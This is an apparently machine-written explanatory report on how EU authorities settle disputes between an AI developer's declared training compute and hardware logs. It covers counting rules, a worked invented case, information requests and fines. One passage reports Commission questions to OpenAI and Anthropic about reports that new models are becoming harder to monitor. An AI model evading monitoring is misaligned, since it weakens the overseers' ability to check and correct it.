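# Procedures for adjudicating disputes over AI developers' reported training compute

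## How a declared figure and a hardware log come to disagree

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data, and a developer can know it before anyone has used the model. Partly for those reasons, some laws attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a threshold. The developer declares the figure, but chips, servers and data centres also leave records of how much computation ran, where and when. These records, or hardware logs, can point to a different figure. In the European Union, the European Commission then decides which figure counts in law, subject to review by the EU's courts.

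The EU's 2024 AI Act sets a compute threshold for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as large language models do. Under Article 51, such a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with these duties.

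Training compute is only an indirect measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend it as the best proxy available before a model is in use. They concede that its link with capability has weakened as developers put more computation into synthetic data and into the model's reasoning after training. They add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, could potentially check it without seeing trade secrets, which is true of few other measures. The disputes this report covers can arise only because such outside checks are possible.

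The threshold itself may change. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of it among the Commission's plans for the year. By April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In September 2026, the figure in Article 51 was still 10^25.

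### What a developer has to report

The AI Act's *Article 52* gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will pass it. Providers usually know well in advance, since they reserve their chips before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for an estimate before the large pre-training run starts. The provider notifies the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold, and otherwise monitors its actual compute use throughout the model's lifecycle. The notification gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains how the provider arrived at it. It goes to the AI Office through EU SEND, a platform for confidential submissions that the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose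 AI models* prescribe.

A declared figure can differ from a hardware log because the figure may be a forecast, while the log records what ran. For example, if training lasts ten days longer than planned and the developer does not correct its estimate, the two will differ even if nobody miscounted.

A developer whose count comes out below the threshold does not have to notify the authorities. Its figure reaches them, if at all, through the technical documentation that Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep up to date. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that documentation covers the computational resources and energy used for the model, and the provider gives it to the AI Office on request. Developers therefore do not have to submit figures a little under 10^25 unless the AI Office asks, even though these are the declarations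 most likely to lead to a dispute.

A company that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, is also exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Such a company might count 9 × 10^24 FLOP, notify nobody and document nothing, but its right to do so would depend on the count being correct.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by that first date. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

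### Two ways of counting

One method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the average fraction of that peak that the chips reached. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

The other method starts from the model:

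training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments on which it trains. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token (the forward pass) takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards (the backward pass) takes about four more. The Commission gives the formula as an approximation for large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For designs that send each token through only part of the network, one counts only the active parameters.

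The two formulas measure different quantities. Six times parameters times tokens gives model FLOP, the operations that the mathematics of training requires. Hardware FLOP is the total number of operations the chips perform, which can be much higher. The largest ordinary reason for the difference is recomputation. The forward pass produces many intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes up scarce memory, so engineers often discard them and calculate them again. With full recomputation, the chips in effect run the forward pass twice, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Hardware FLOP is then a third higher than model FLOP for the same training.

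The hardware formula can give either total, depending on which utilisation figure one enters. Engineers distinguish model utilisation, which counts only the required operations, from hardware utilisation, which counts every operation the chips perform. The Commission refers to "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip) without defining it further. The standard monitoring tool for Nvidia's chips uses "GPU utilisation" for a third measure, the share of time during which the chip was running any program. A chip can be running a program 95% of the time and still perform only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of.

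### What the Commission counts

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025 and has probably not revised them since. The only contrary evidence is Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, which dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the content of the 2025 text. In May 2026 the official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), carried only the 2025 date. The press release that opened the enforcement period, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists the guidelines without mentioning a new version. Mayer Brown most likely wrote the wrong year.

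The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to directly update the parameters, to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, and to train any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or used as its starting point.

The Commission also lists what a provider may leave out:

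- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- research that improved the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments in data generation
- training the larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns by distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning
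- recomputation of activations to save memory

Under these rules, a provider may estimate compute by any method, as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It should also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

The guidelines define "training compute" in two ways, which makes honest disagreement more likely. For a model without systemic risk, the term covers only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. When the question is whether a model has systemic risk, it means the wider, cumulative amount. A developer who is confident that its model has no systemic risk will naturally report the narrower figure, even though the wider one is needed to confirm that the model has none.

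The Commission's guidelines do not bind a court. They are its reading of the Act, which only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret authoritatively. There is also no technical standard to use instead. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law's implementation updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standard on general-purpose models.

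### An invented case

Suppose that a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It calculates 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP with the model-based formula, puts this figure in its documentation and notifies nobody. A data centre log that is found later records 6,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, working on the project for 50 days at 50% hardware utilisation.

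| Quantity | Working | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Hardware log | 6,000 × 10^15 × 4,320,000 seconds × 0.5 | 1.296 × 10^25 |
| Gap | log minus declaration | 3.96 × 10^24 |
| Full recomputation | 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Remainder | gap minus recomputation | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Log without recomputation | 1.296 × 10^25 minus 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.96 × 10^24 |

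The log's total is 44% higher than the declared figure, and the threshold lies between them. If the log's total is correct, the developer has missed a notification and other duties that don't apply to models below the threshold.

Yet about three quarters of the gap is recomputation, which the Commission does not count. Without it, the total is 9.96 × 10^24, less than half a percent below the threshold. A hardware utilisation of 50.2% instead of 50%, or another four hours of running time, would put the model over. The Commission wants the figure in a notification rounded to two significant digits, which gives 1.0 × 10^25. This equals the threshold, so it is still not above it.

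The remainder of 9.6 × 10^23 could have several origins. Large training runs crash, and the chips then repeat the work done since the last saved copy. The Commission's list does not mention restarts, but under the general rule the lost work probably falls outside the count, since it added nothing to the finished model. The chips may instead have generated synthetic training data. At two operations per parameter per token, a model of the same size could have produced 4.8 trillion tokens, nearly a third of the training set, with that much compute. Or the developer may have used the compute for something it has not declared, such as a later round of training.

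The 30% margin is of limited help to the developer. Thirty percent of the declared figure is 2.7 × 10^24, so the margin gives a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The log's total without recomputation falls well within that range, but its raw total falls outside it. The range also extends past the threshold, as it does for any declaration above about 7.7 × 10^24. The margin applies to the quality of the estimate, whereas the presumption in Article 51 depends on the computation actually used. The guidelines contain no exemption for a model that used more than 10^25 but whose developer made a fair estimate.

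### Five kinds of dispute

The two sides in this case could be disagreeing about any of five matters, and a person competent to settle one may not be competent to settle another.

The two sides may disagree only about the arithmetic. Someone may have counted spare chips as working ones or entered the wrong peak speed. The second mistake is easy to make because current chips have more than one peak speed, running 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Confusing different measures of utilisation can cause an even larger error. With the same chips running for the same 50 days, a hardware utilisation of 50% gives 1.296 × 10^25, a model utilisation of 34.7% gives the developer's 9.0 × 10^24, and a "busy" reading of 95% gives 2.46 × 10^25. Such a dispute needs a competent engineer with access to the inputs to redo the calculation, which should settle most of it once both sides have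 seen the result.

What counts toward the total is a legal question that engineers cannot settle. The Commission interprets the rules first, and the Court of Justice has the final say. If recomputation counted, the model would stand at 1.2 × 10^25, over the threshold, before anyone had examined the remainder. The Commission currently excludes recomputation, but warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology does. Discarded runs are harder to classify. An exploratory run that taught the engineers something is excluded. But if the developer abandoned a big run halfway and used its weights as the starting point for the next attempt, that run would seem to count under the rule on pre-existing weights.

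Whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data is the best example of a rule in real doubt. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. Read literally, this test excludes synthetic data generation, because generating text does not update any parameters. Recital 111 of the Act, however, expressly lists synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the activities whose computation counts. A recital guides the interpretation of an EU law but imposes no duties of its own, and the operative words of Article 51 are only "computation used for its training". A developer could therefore argue that generating data comes before training and is not part of it.

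The European Commission has partly followed the recital. It counts every forward pass used to generate private synthetic data, including those for samples the developer threw away, so if a model wrote a hundred samples and the developer used ten, all hundred count. It counts nothing for publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody may be able to tell them from other public text. In the invented case, if the remainder went into synthetic data, the count is 9.96 × 10^24 if the developer kept the data to itself and 9.0 × 10^24 if it published them. The recital is explicit enough that the developer would probably lose an argument for leaving private data out, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

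Sometimes both sides accept the log and the counting rules but disagree about which model a run belongs to. The Commission treats a large pre-training run, and everything the same provider or someone acting for it later develops from that run, as one model. In the invented case, the remainder would therefore count towards the declared model if it was fine-tuning for a version sold under another name, but not if it was pre-training for a separate, smaller model. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Settling these disputes requires establishing the facts from job records and the lineage of the weights, then applying a legal definition of "model" to them.

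A log may also be incomplete. The 6,000 chips might be all there were, or only those in one building. Whoever alleges a second site has to find it, and a developer who denies having one is trying to prove a negative. Erben and colleagues separate the problem of checking a declared amount from that of checking that no run has gone undeclared, and for the second they turn to whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large computing clusters. Recalculation can't show whether a log is complete, so the adjudicator has to infer this from whatever evidence there is, and the decision may well depend on who bears the burden of proof. In the invented case the developer has only 4 × 10^22 FLOP to spare, so a missing record of even a small job could change the outcome.

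Finally, someone may have tampered with the log or made it up. An employee with a grievance could inflate it, and a company could trim it before handing it over. This calls for a forensic finding about where the file came from and who has had access to it. Tampering by a developer is more serious than a mistake of law, such as misreading the rule on recomputation, because it gives the authorities reason to doubt everything else the developer sends them.

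### What hardware logs exist today

The log in the invented case is tidier than most of the records a data centre can produce. Scheduling software records which job ran on which chips and for how long, and monitoring systems sample how busy the chips were and how much power they drew. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud company also has bills. Companies keep these records for maintenance and invoicing, in whatever format and for as long as suits them, and somebody has to combine them to get a FLOP count for one model.

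Utilisation is usually the least reliable input to the hardware formula. Two of the worked examples in the European Commission's guidelines use this formula. In both, the chip-hours come from documentation published with the model (370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip in one of them), but the 50% utilisation is an assumption. If the true value were 35%, the compute estimate would be 30% lower.

Who keeps the log also matters. A cloud company's log is at least kept by someone other than the developer, but a developer that owns its data centres writes both the declaration and the log, so any discrepancy is between two of its own records. Logs that would show whether their keeper had altered them are mostly still a proposal.

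The European Commission asks for a compute figure and an account of the method in a notification, but not for a hardware log. An employee might use the Commission's Whistleblower Tool, which is for people who work with AI providers, to submit a log that contradicts the figure. Otherwise, the AI Office has to demand the log.

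## The AI Office's power to demand compute records

The AI Office can demand a hardware log under Article 91 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 91* states that the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the Act requires it to keep, and for any additional information necessary to assess its compliance. Raw hardware logs, job records and cloud bills count as additional information because the Act does not require providers to produce them. The Commission can also use this power to ask a developer how it counted its training compute if the developer released an open-source model, counted 9 × 10^24 FLOP and therefore documented nothing.

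### From dialogue to answer

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before sending a request, but does not have to. It has held similar talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, since the duties began to apply in 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which they do not suffice. In a dispute over compute, talks could clear up most arithmetic mistakes, because engineers from both sides can compare their inputs. They also give the developer early notice of which records the Office wants, and Article 91 does not require the developer to preserve those records in the meantime.

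The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The article leaves the length of the deadline to the Commission.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, may also prompt a request. If the panel submits a "duly substantiated request", the Commission may demand information that the panel needs for its work, as long as the demand is necessary and proportionate. One of the panel's tasks is to alert the Office to models that it suspects of posing systemic risk, according to an overview of enforcement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. If the panel believed that an undeclared model had passed 10^25 FLOP, it could therefore ask the Commission to obtain the compute records, and the Commission would decide whether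 to do so.

The provider or its representative must answer the request. If the provider is a company, the answer must come from the people authorised to represent it by law or by the company's statutes. The engineer who keeps the compute spreadsheet cannot answer for the company without that authority. A lawyer may send the reply, but the client remains fully responsible for its contents.

A provider that gives an incorrect or incomplete answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For compute records, the rule against incomplete answers matters most. A developer that sends accurate logs from one data centre but leaves out a second has given an incomplete answer.

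### What the Office would ask for

Many developers already have a summary to send. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for showing compliance with the Act, includes a model documentation form. The version for the AI Office has fields for the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the energy used and the total training compute, each to at least two significant digits, and for the method behind the compute figure. It also has fields for the length of training, to at least one significant digit, in calendar days and in "hardware days" (the number of days' work by each type of chip). Signatories must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market.

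*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code of practice. Meta had not signed it as of May 2026. Christoph adds that companies that have not signed can expect more requests and will have to give more detail.

An official can use the form to roughly check a declaration. In the invented case, 6,000 chips running for 50 days make 300,000 hardware days, which the developer would enter as 3 × 10^5. Because that entry is rounded, the actual number could be anywhere from 250,000 to 350,000. The chips would therefore have needed an average utilisation between 30% and 42% to produce the declared 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for large models, so an official who had only the form would see nothing wrong.

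To go further, the Office would need the records behind the form:

| Record | What it would help to settle in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Inventory of clusters and chips for each phase of training | Whether there were 6,000 chips or more, and how many were spares |
| Job records with start and end times | Whether the run lasted 50 days, and which jobs were restarts or belonged to another model |
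| Utilisation readings, with the definition of the measure | Whether the 50% is hardware utilisation, model utilisation or "busy" time |
| Numerical precision of each phase | Which of the chips' peak speeds to use |
| Training configuration | The parameter count, and how much recomputation took place |
| Token counts for each phase, including generated text | Whether the remainder went into synthetic data or a later round of training |
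| Cloud invoices and electricity bills | Whether other companies billed for a matching amount of use, here about 7.2 million chip-hours |

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers keep much of this for verification: cluster specifications for each phase, measured utilisation, training duration, details of the architecture, and the estimation method with its assumptions. Invoices are not on their list but should be, because another company writes them for its own purposes and a developer would find them harder to alter than its own logs.

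### The first requests

The AI Office first used the power on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it became available. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

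Public accounts differ on how many companies had to answer which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received letters, and that the letters concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. The Commission repeated the total on 1 September without naming the companies. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026), an AFP report of that announcement, says Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright.

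An interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, suggests that the figure of 30 combines two groups. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, among them developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Separately, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not say how many developers were in this second group, and said some had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

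None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. Borak's phrase "how they train their models" could cover compute, but Euractiv's version suggests that the questions about training concerned data and copyright. But Mätzler infers from the letters that the Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, which a provider can hardly do without counting compute. The later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also concerned other matters. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked the two companies for more information about recent safety incidents, the changes they had made in response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

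### What "simple" means

The title of the August letters comes from EU competition law, where it has a precise meaning. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can send a company a simple request. The company may decline to answer, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. The Commission can instead compel an answer by formal decision, which must state the penalties for not answering and the company's right to go to court, as Wolters Kluwer's *Limits on EU information requests in competition investigations* explains.

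Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply" the information. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, the Commission may fine a provider for failing to comply with a request or for giving a deficient answer. Under this wording, a company that ignored the August letter would already be in breach.

In practice, the Commission may be more lenient than the text suggests. Euractiv reports that it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that companies risk a fine if they ignore the second. As under the rules for simple requests, the only fines that Article 91 requires the letter to mention are those for wrong answers. A company fined for ignoring a letter headed "simple" could therefore argue with some force that the heading had misled it, though this argument would not help a company that had answered falsely.

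The European Commission's Procedural Regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), governs model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, but has no separate procedure for information requests. It confirms that the Commission may use its Article 91 power before it opens proceedings, so the Office can ask for logs while it is still deciding whether there is a case.

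### Limits from competition law

The EU courts have not yet ruled on a request under Article 91, but they have ruled on many information requests in competition cases. A developer resisting a demand for raw logs would start from three of those judgments. All three concerned formal decisions, so they apply by analogy, and most clearly to a request that the provider has to answer.

In March 2016, the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision requesting information in **HeidelbergCement (C-247/14 P)** because its statement of reasons was "excessively succinct, vague and generic". The Commission suspected cement makers of sharing markets and coordinating prices. It had inspected several of them in November 2008 and September 2009, and had sent HeidelbergCement three requests for information by April 2010, according to PYMNTS. The decision that followed included a 94-page questionnaire,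 according to Willkie's *The Court of Justice annuls a request for information* (2016). The questions covered 12 member states and ten years. Competition Policy International (2016) explains that the timing counted against the Commission, which could have described its suspicions more precisely after more than two years of investigation.

A demand for "all cluster logs since 2023, to assess compliance with the AI Act" would have the same weakness. In a safer request, the Office would name the model, the period and the duty in question, such as notification under Article 52, and say that it has reason to doubt the declared figure. It would have to be more specific after a year of dialogue with the developer than in a first letter. If the doubt began with a leaked log, however, a detailed explanation could identify the employee who leaked it. In competition cases, the Commission must state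 what it suspects but need not hand over its evidence at this stage, and the same rule would give a whistleblower some protection. The law firm Clifford Chance (2016) expected the judgment to restrain simple requests as well as formal ones.

**Qualcomm (C-466/19 P)** concerns the necessity and burden of information requests. The Commission was investigating whether Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, had used predatory prices against Icera, a smaller rival. In March 2017, after sending Qualcomm its formal objections, the Commission adopted a decision demanding more information. IPWatchdog's *Qualcomm Suffers Court Setback in EU Antitrust Case* (2021) describes six grounds of challenge, including that the information was unnecessary and went beyond the scope of the investigation. Qualcomm also complained of a disproportionate burden. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed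 the case in 2019. According to Mondaq, it held that the Commission may keep gathering facts after sending its objections, partly to take account of the company's reply. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2021. NDTV (2021) quotes it as saying that "it is for the Commission to decide" whether information is necessary.

The developer in the invented case would probably lose on both points. Utilisation readings bear directly on the disputed figure, and a summary is no substitute when the summary is what the Office wants to check. The raw logs would be large. If the monitoring software took one reading from each chip every ten seconds, 6,000 chips would produce about 2.6 billion readings in 50 days. But software can export those readings, which is less work than reconstructing years of commercial decisions. A company that has signed the Code of Practice could also argue that the form limits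 the Office to requesting items that are "strictly necessary". That limit applies to the items on the form, however, and elsewhere in the code signatories agree to supply any additional information the Office needs for its tasks. The Office would have a weaker case if it demanded logs for every model the company had ever trained.

**Orkem (374/87)** limits the Commission's power to compel self-incriminating answers. The Commission suspected a cartel among thermoplastics producers and ordered Orkem, a French chemical company, to answer a list of questions. In 1989 the Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to hand over documents and state facts, even if they help to prove its own infringement. But it may not compel answers that amount to admitting the infringement, which the Commission must prove. The Court therefore struck down questions about the purpose of the producers'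 price measures but let the factual questions stand. Qualcomm later invoked the privilege against self-incrimination before the General Court, without success.

The Office may demand existing logs and ask factual questions, such as how many chips ran and on which dates. It may not ask "Why did you conceal the second run?", because any direct answer would concede that there was something to conceal. It is less clear whether the Office may order a company to recalculate its total under the Commission's counting rules. By reporting a result above 10^25, the company would come close to admitting that it should have notified the Commission about the model. But the result is also a technical fact, and passing the threshold is not in itself an infringement. The Office could avoid this dispute by requesting the inputs and calculating the total itself.

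### Records that other companies hold

In competition cases, the Commission can request information from third parties as well as from the companies under investigation, as Clifford Chance notes. Article 91 mentions only "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the Commission cannot use it to compel a cloud company to produce a customer's job records, or a chipmaker to produce its sales figures. Google and Amazon both develop models and rent out chips, but the article covers only information needed to assess the compliance of the provider that receives the request. A question to Google about another developer's training run would therefore fall outside it.

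Losing the chipmaker's evidence is not serious, because a chipmaker knows how many chips it sold but rarely what ran on them. Losing the cloud company's logs and bills is more serious, because they may be the only records that the developer did not produce itself.

The Commission can try to obtain a cloud company's records in two ways. The first is for the company to volunteer them, which the Procedural Regulation allows. But a company that does so also agrees that the Commission may give the developer access to them, subject to protection for business secrets, and it may hesitate to provide evidence against a large customer on those terms. The second is to ask the developer for its cloud invoices and any usage records it can download from its account. The Commission could reasonably treat a refusal to download them as an incomplete answer. Article 91 does not specify whether the developer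 must also try to obtain records that the cloud company keeps but its customers cannot see. Under the Code of Practice, developers can enter "N/A" for energy use on the Code's form when a compute or hardware provider has withheld critical information, provided that they state what kind of information is missing. The form has no such option for training compute.

### No power to search a data centre

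The AI Act does not give the Commission the power to inspect the premises of general-purpose model providers, as the law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out. The Commission does have powers of inspection under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and in competition cases, where its officials can arrive at a company's premises unannounced and copy what they find. The AI Act also does not let the Commission interview a provider's staff or take statements from them. Article 92 provides for access to a model, and even to the infrastructure that hosts it, but for evaluating the model rather than searching the company's archives.

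Orrick identifies one exception. When the same company supplies a model and an AI system built on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office supervises the system with the powers of a market surveillance authority (a body that checks products for compliance), including the power to inspect sites. Most large developers sell such systems. But the exception exists so that the Office can check the system. If inspectors used it to look for evidence of the model's training compute, the developer would have a good argument that this was the wrong purpose.

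Without inspections, the developer chooses which files to copy, and the Office learns of a missing file only if something else refers to it. Competition law allows inspections. In a case about industrial bags, Orrick reports, a company's fine rose by 10%, or €10.5 million, because an employee destroyed one document, although the company later produced a copy. An employee who deleted a month of job records before answering an Article 91 request would be much less likely to be caught.

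### Whether the provider's documents are enough

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. They also ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

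The AI Office could reasonably rely on the providers' own documents instead. A developer knows its training runs better than any official does, and for most companies near the threshold, the fine for a false answer would be far larger than the cost of meeting the extra duties. Detailed logs also reveal how a company trains its models, so the Office would have to protect any copies it held. The Office is small, and Christoph considers it significantly under-resourced for its mandate. He cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the letter's three organisers, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

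The weakness of this case is that a fine deters a developer only if it thinks it might be caught. When the same company writes the declaration, the form and the log, officials can check whether the three agree, but a developer that leaves a second site out of all three will pass that check. Documents are good enough for disputes over arithmetic or counting rules, where both sides accept the records, but they are poor evidence that the records are complete or unaltered.

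Verifying compute records is most useful for models with declared totals a little under 10^25 FLOP. A developer that has notified the AI Office of a model at 10^26 FLOP already has the extra duties, and no plausible error in its logs would change that.

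## From a disputed figure to a designation or a fine

If the records contradict a developer's declared figure, the AI Office gathers the evidence and prepares the case, and the European Commission adopts the decision. No separate tribunal hears the case first. A developer that disagrees has to go to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

An under-reported figure can lead to a designation, a fine or both. A designation is a decision that the model poses systemic risk, and it brings the extra duties. A fine punishes the provider for failing to submit the notification, giving the Office a false answer or a similar violation. The Commission can designate a model even if its provider made an honest mistake, but it can fine the provider only for acting intentionally or negligently.

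### Designation without a notification

Article 52 of the AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model that presents systemic risks if nobody has notified the Commission of it. *Recital 113*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers both models not previously known to meet the criteria and models that the provider failed to report.

In theory, a model that has passed 10^25 FLOP does not need a designation, because the presumption in Article 51 already applies to it. But a provider that denies its model has passed the threshold will probably act as if it had no extra duties. A designation gives the provider a dated decision that it must either obey or challenge. The outcome also becomes public, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

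The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Besides training compute, these include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. In the invented case, where the outcome depends on a tiny difference in utilisation, the Commission could designate the model without settling the utilisation figure if the model were capable and widely used. But such a designation would not establish that the developer should have notified the Commission about the model earlier, so it would not support a fine for failing to notify.

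The Procedural Regulation does not cover designations, so its deadlines and page limits do not apply to them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual decision against them. The Commission would therefore have to put its figures to the provider, but it could decide how to do so and how long to allow for a reply.

A designated provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so a recount of old logs would probably not qualify. The right also applies only to designations under Annex XIII, so a provider may not have it if the Commission designated its model only because nobody had notified it. If a developer thinks the Commission has miscounted, the better route is to go to court, which it has about two months to do.

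### Grounds for a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, it equals 30% of turnover. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice.

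The Commission can fine a provider on four grounds, two of which matter most in a compute dispute. The first is infringing the Act, which includes missing the notification and then neglecting the extra duties. The second is failing to answer an information request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The other two are ignoring a measure the Commission has requested and refusing it access to the model.

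These grounds are independent of each other. Suppose the developer in the invented case leaves a second data centre out of its answer to the AI Office, and the full records show that the model was below the threshold. The developer did not have to give notice of the model, but it could still be fined for the incomplete answer.

It is less clear whether the rule on false information covers a wrong figure that a provider gives in a notification rather than in answer to a request. In Article 101, the words "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" directly follow the reference to information requests, so a provider could argue that they apply only to answers to those requests. The AI Office can avoid this problem by using an Article 91 request to ask the provider to confirm its figure, because a provider that repeats the wrong figure has then given a false answer to a request.

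### Honest mistakes and negligent ones

The AI Act does not define "intentionally or negligently", but the EU courts have interpreted the same words in other laws. In Schenker (C-681/11), a 2013 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the test is whether a company could have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive. Not knowing that it was breaking the law is no excuse, nor is mistaken advice from a lawyer. In Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21), the Court applied a similar test to data protection fines in 2023 and ruled that they cannot be imposed without fault.

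No court has applied this test to a compute count. By analogy, the likely results are as follows:

| Error in the declared figure | Likely view |
|---|---|
| The provider measured carefully, documented its assumptions and missed a tiny overrun | Not negligent |
| The provider left out work repeated after crashes, which the Commission's guidelines do not mention | Probably not negligent |
| The provider made an estimate before training and never updated it, although it was close to the threshold | Negligent |
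| An engineer entered the chips' 16-bit peak speed for a run in 8-bit arithmetic, which halved the total | Negligent |
| The provider left out private synthetic data because it disagreed with the guidelines | No infringement if the courts agree with the provider; otherwise at least negligent, because the guidelines had warned it |
| The provider knowingly left out a second data centre | Intentional |

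Large developers will find it hard to claim they didn't know their model would cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. A company that has reserved enough chips for 3 × 10^25 FLOP should expect to pass 10^25. But no plan is accurate to half a percent, the margin in the invented case, so the recital is weak evidence of what a developer knew when its model ends up right at the threshold. If the developer in that case had counted carefully and the true total turned out to be 1.001 × 10^25, the fair result would be a designation and no fine.

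### How a fining case proceeds

The European Commission's Procedural Regulation sets out the steps. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the power to impose fines took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under Article 5, the Commission may open proceedings over any conduct for which Article 101 allows a fine. Article 5 does not specify how strong the suspicion must be. Since the Commission can demand records before it opens a case, it will usually have the disputed log by then.

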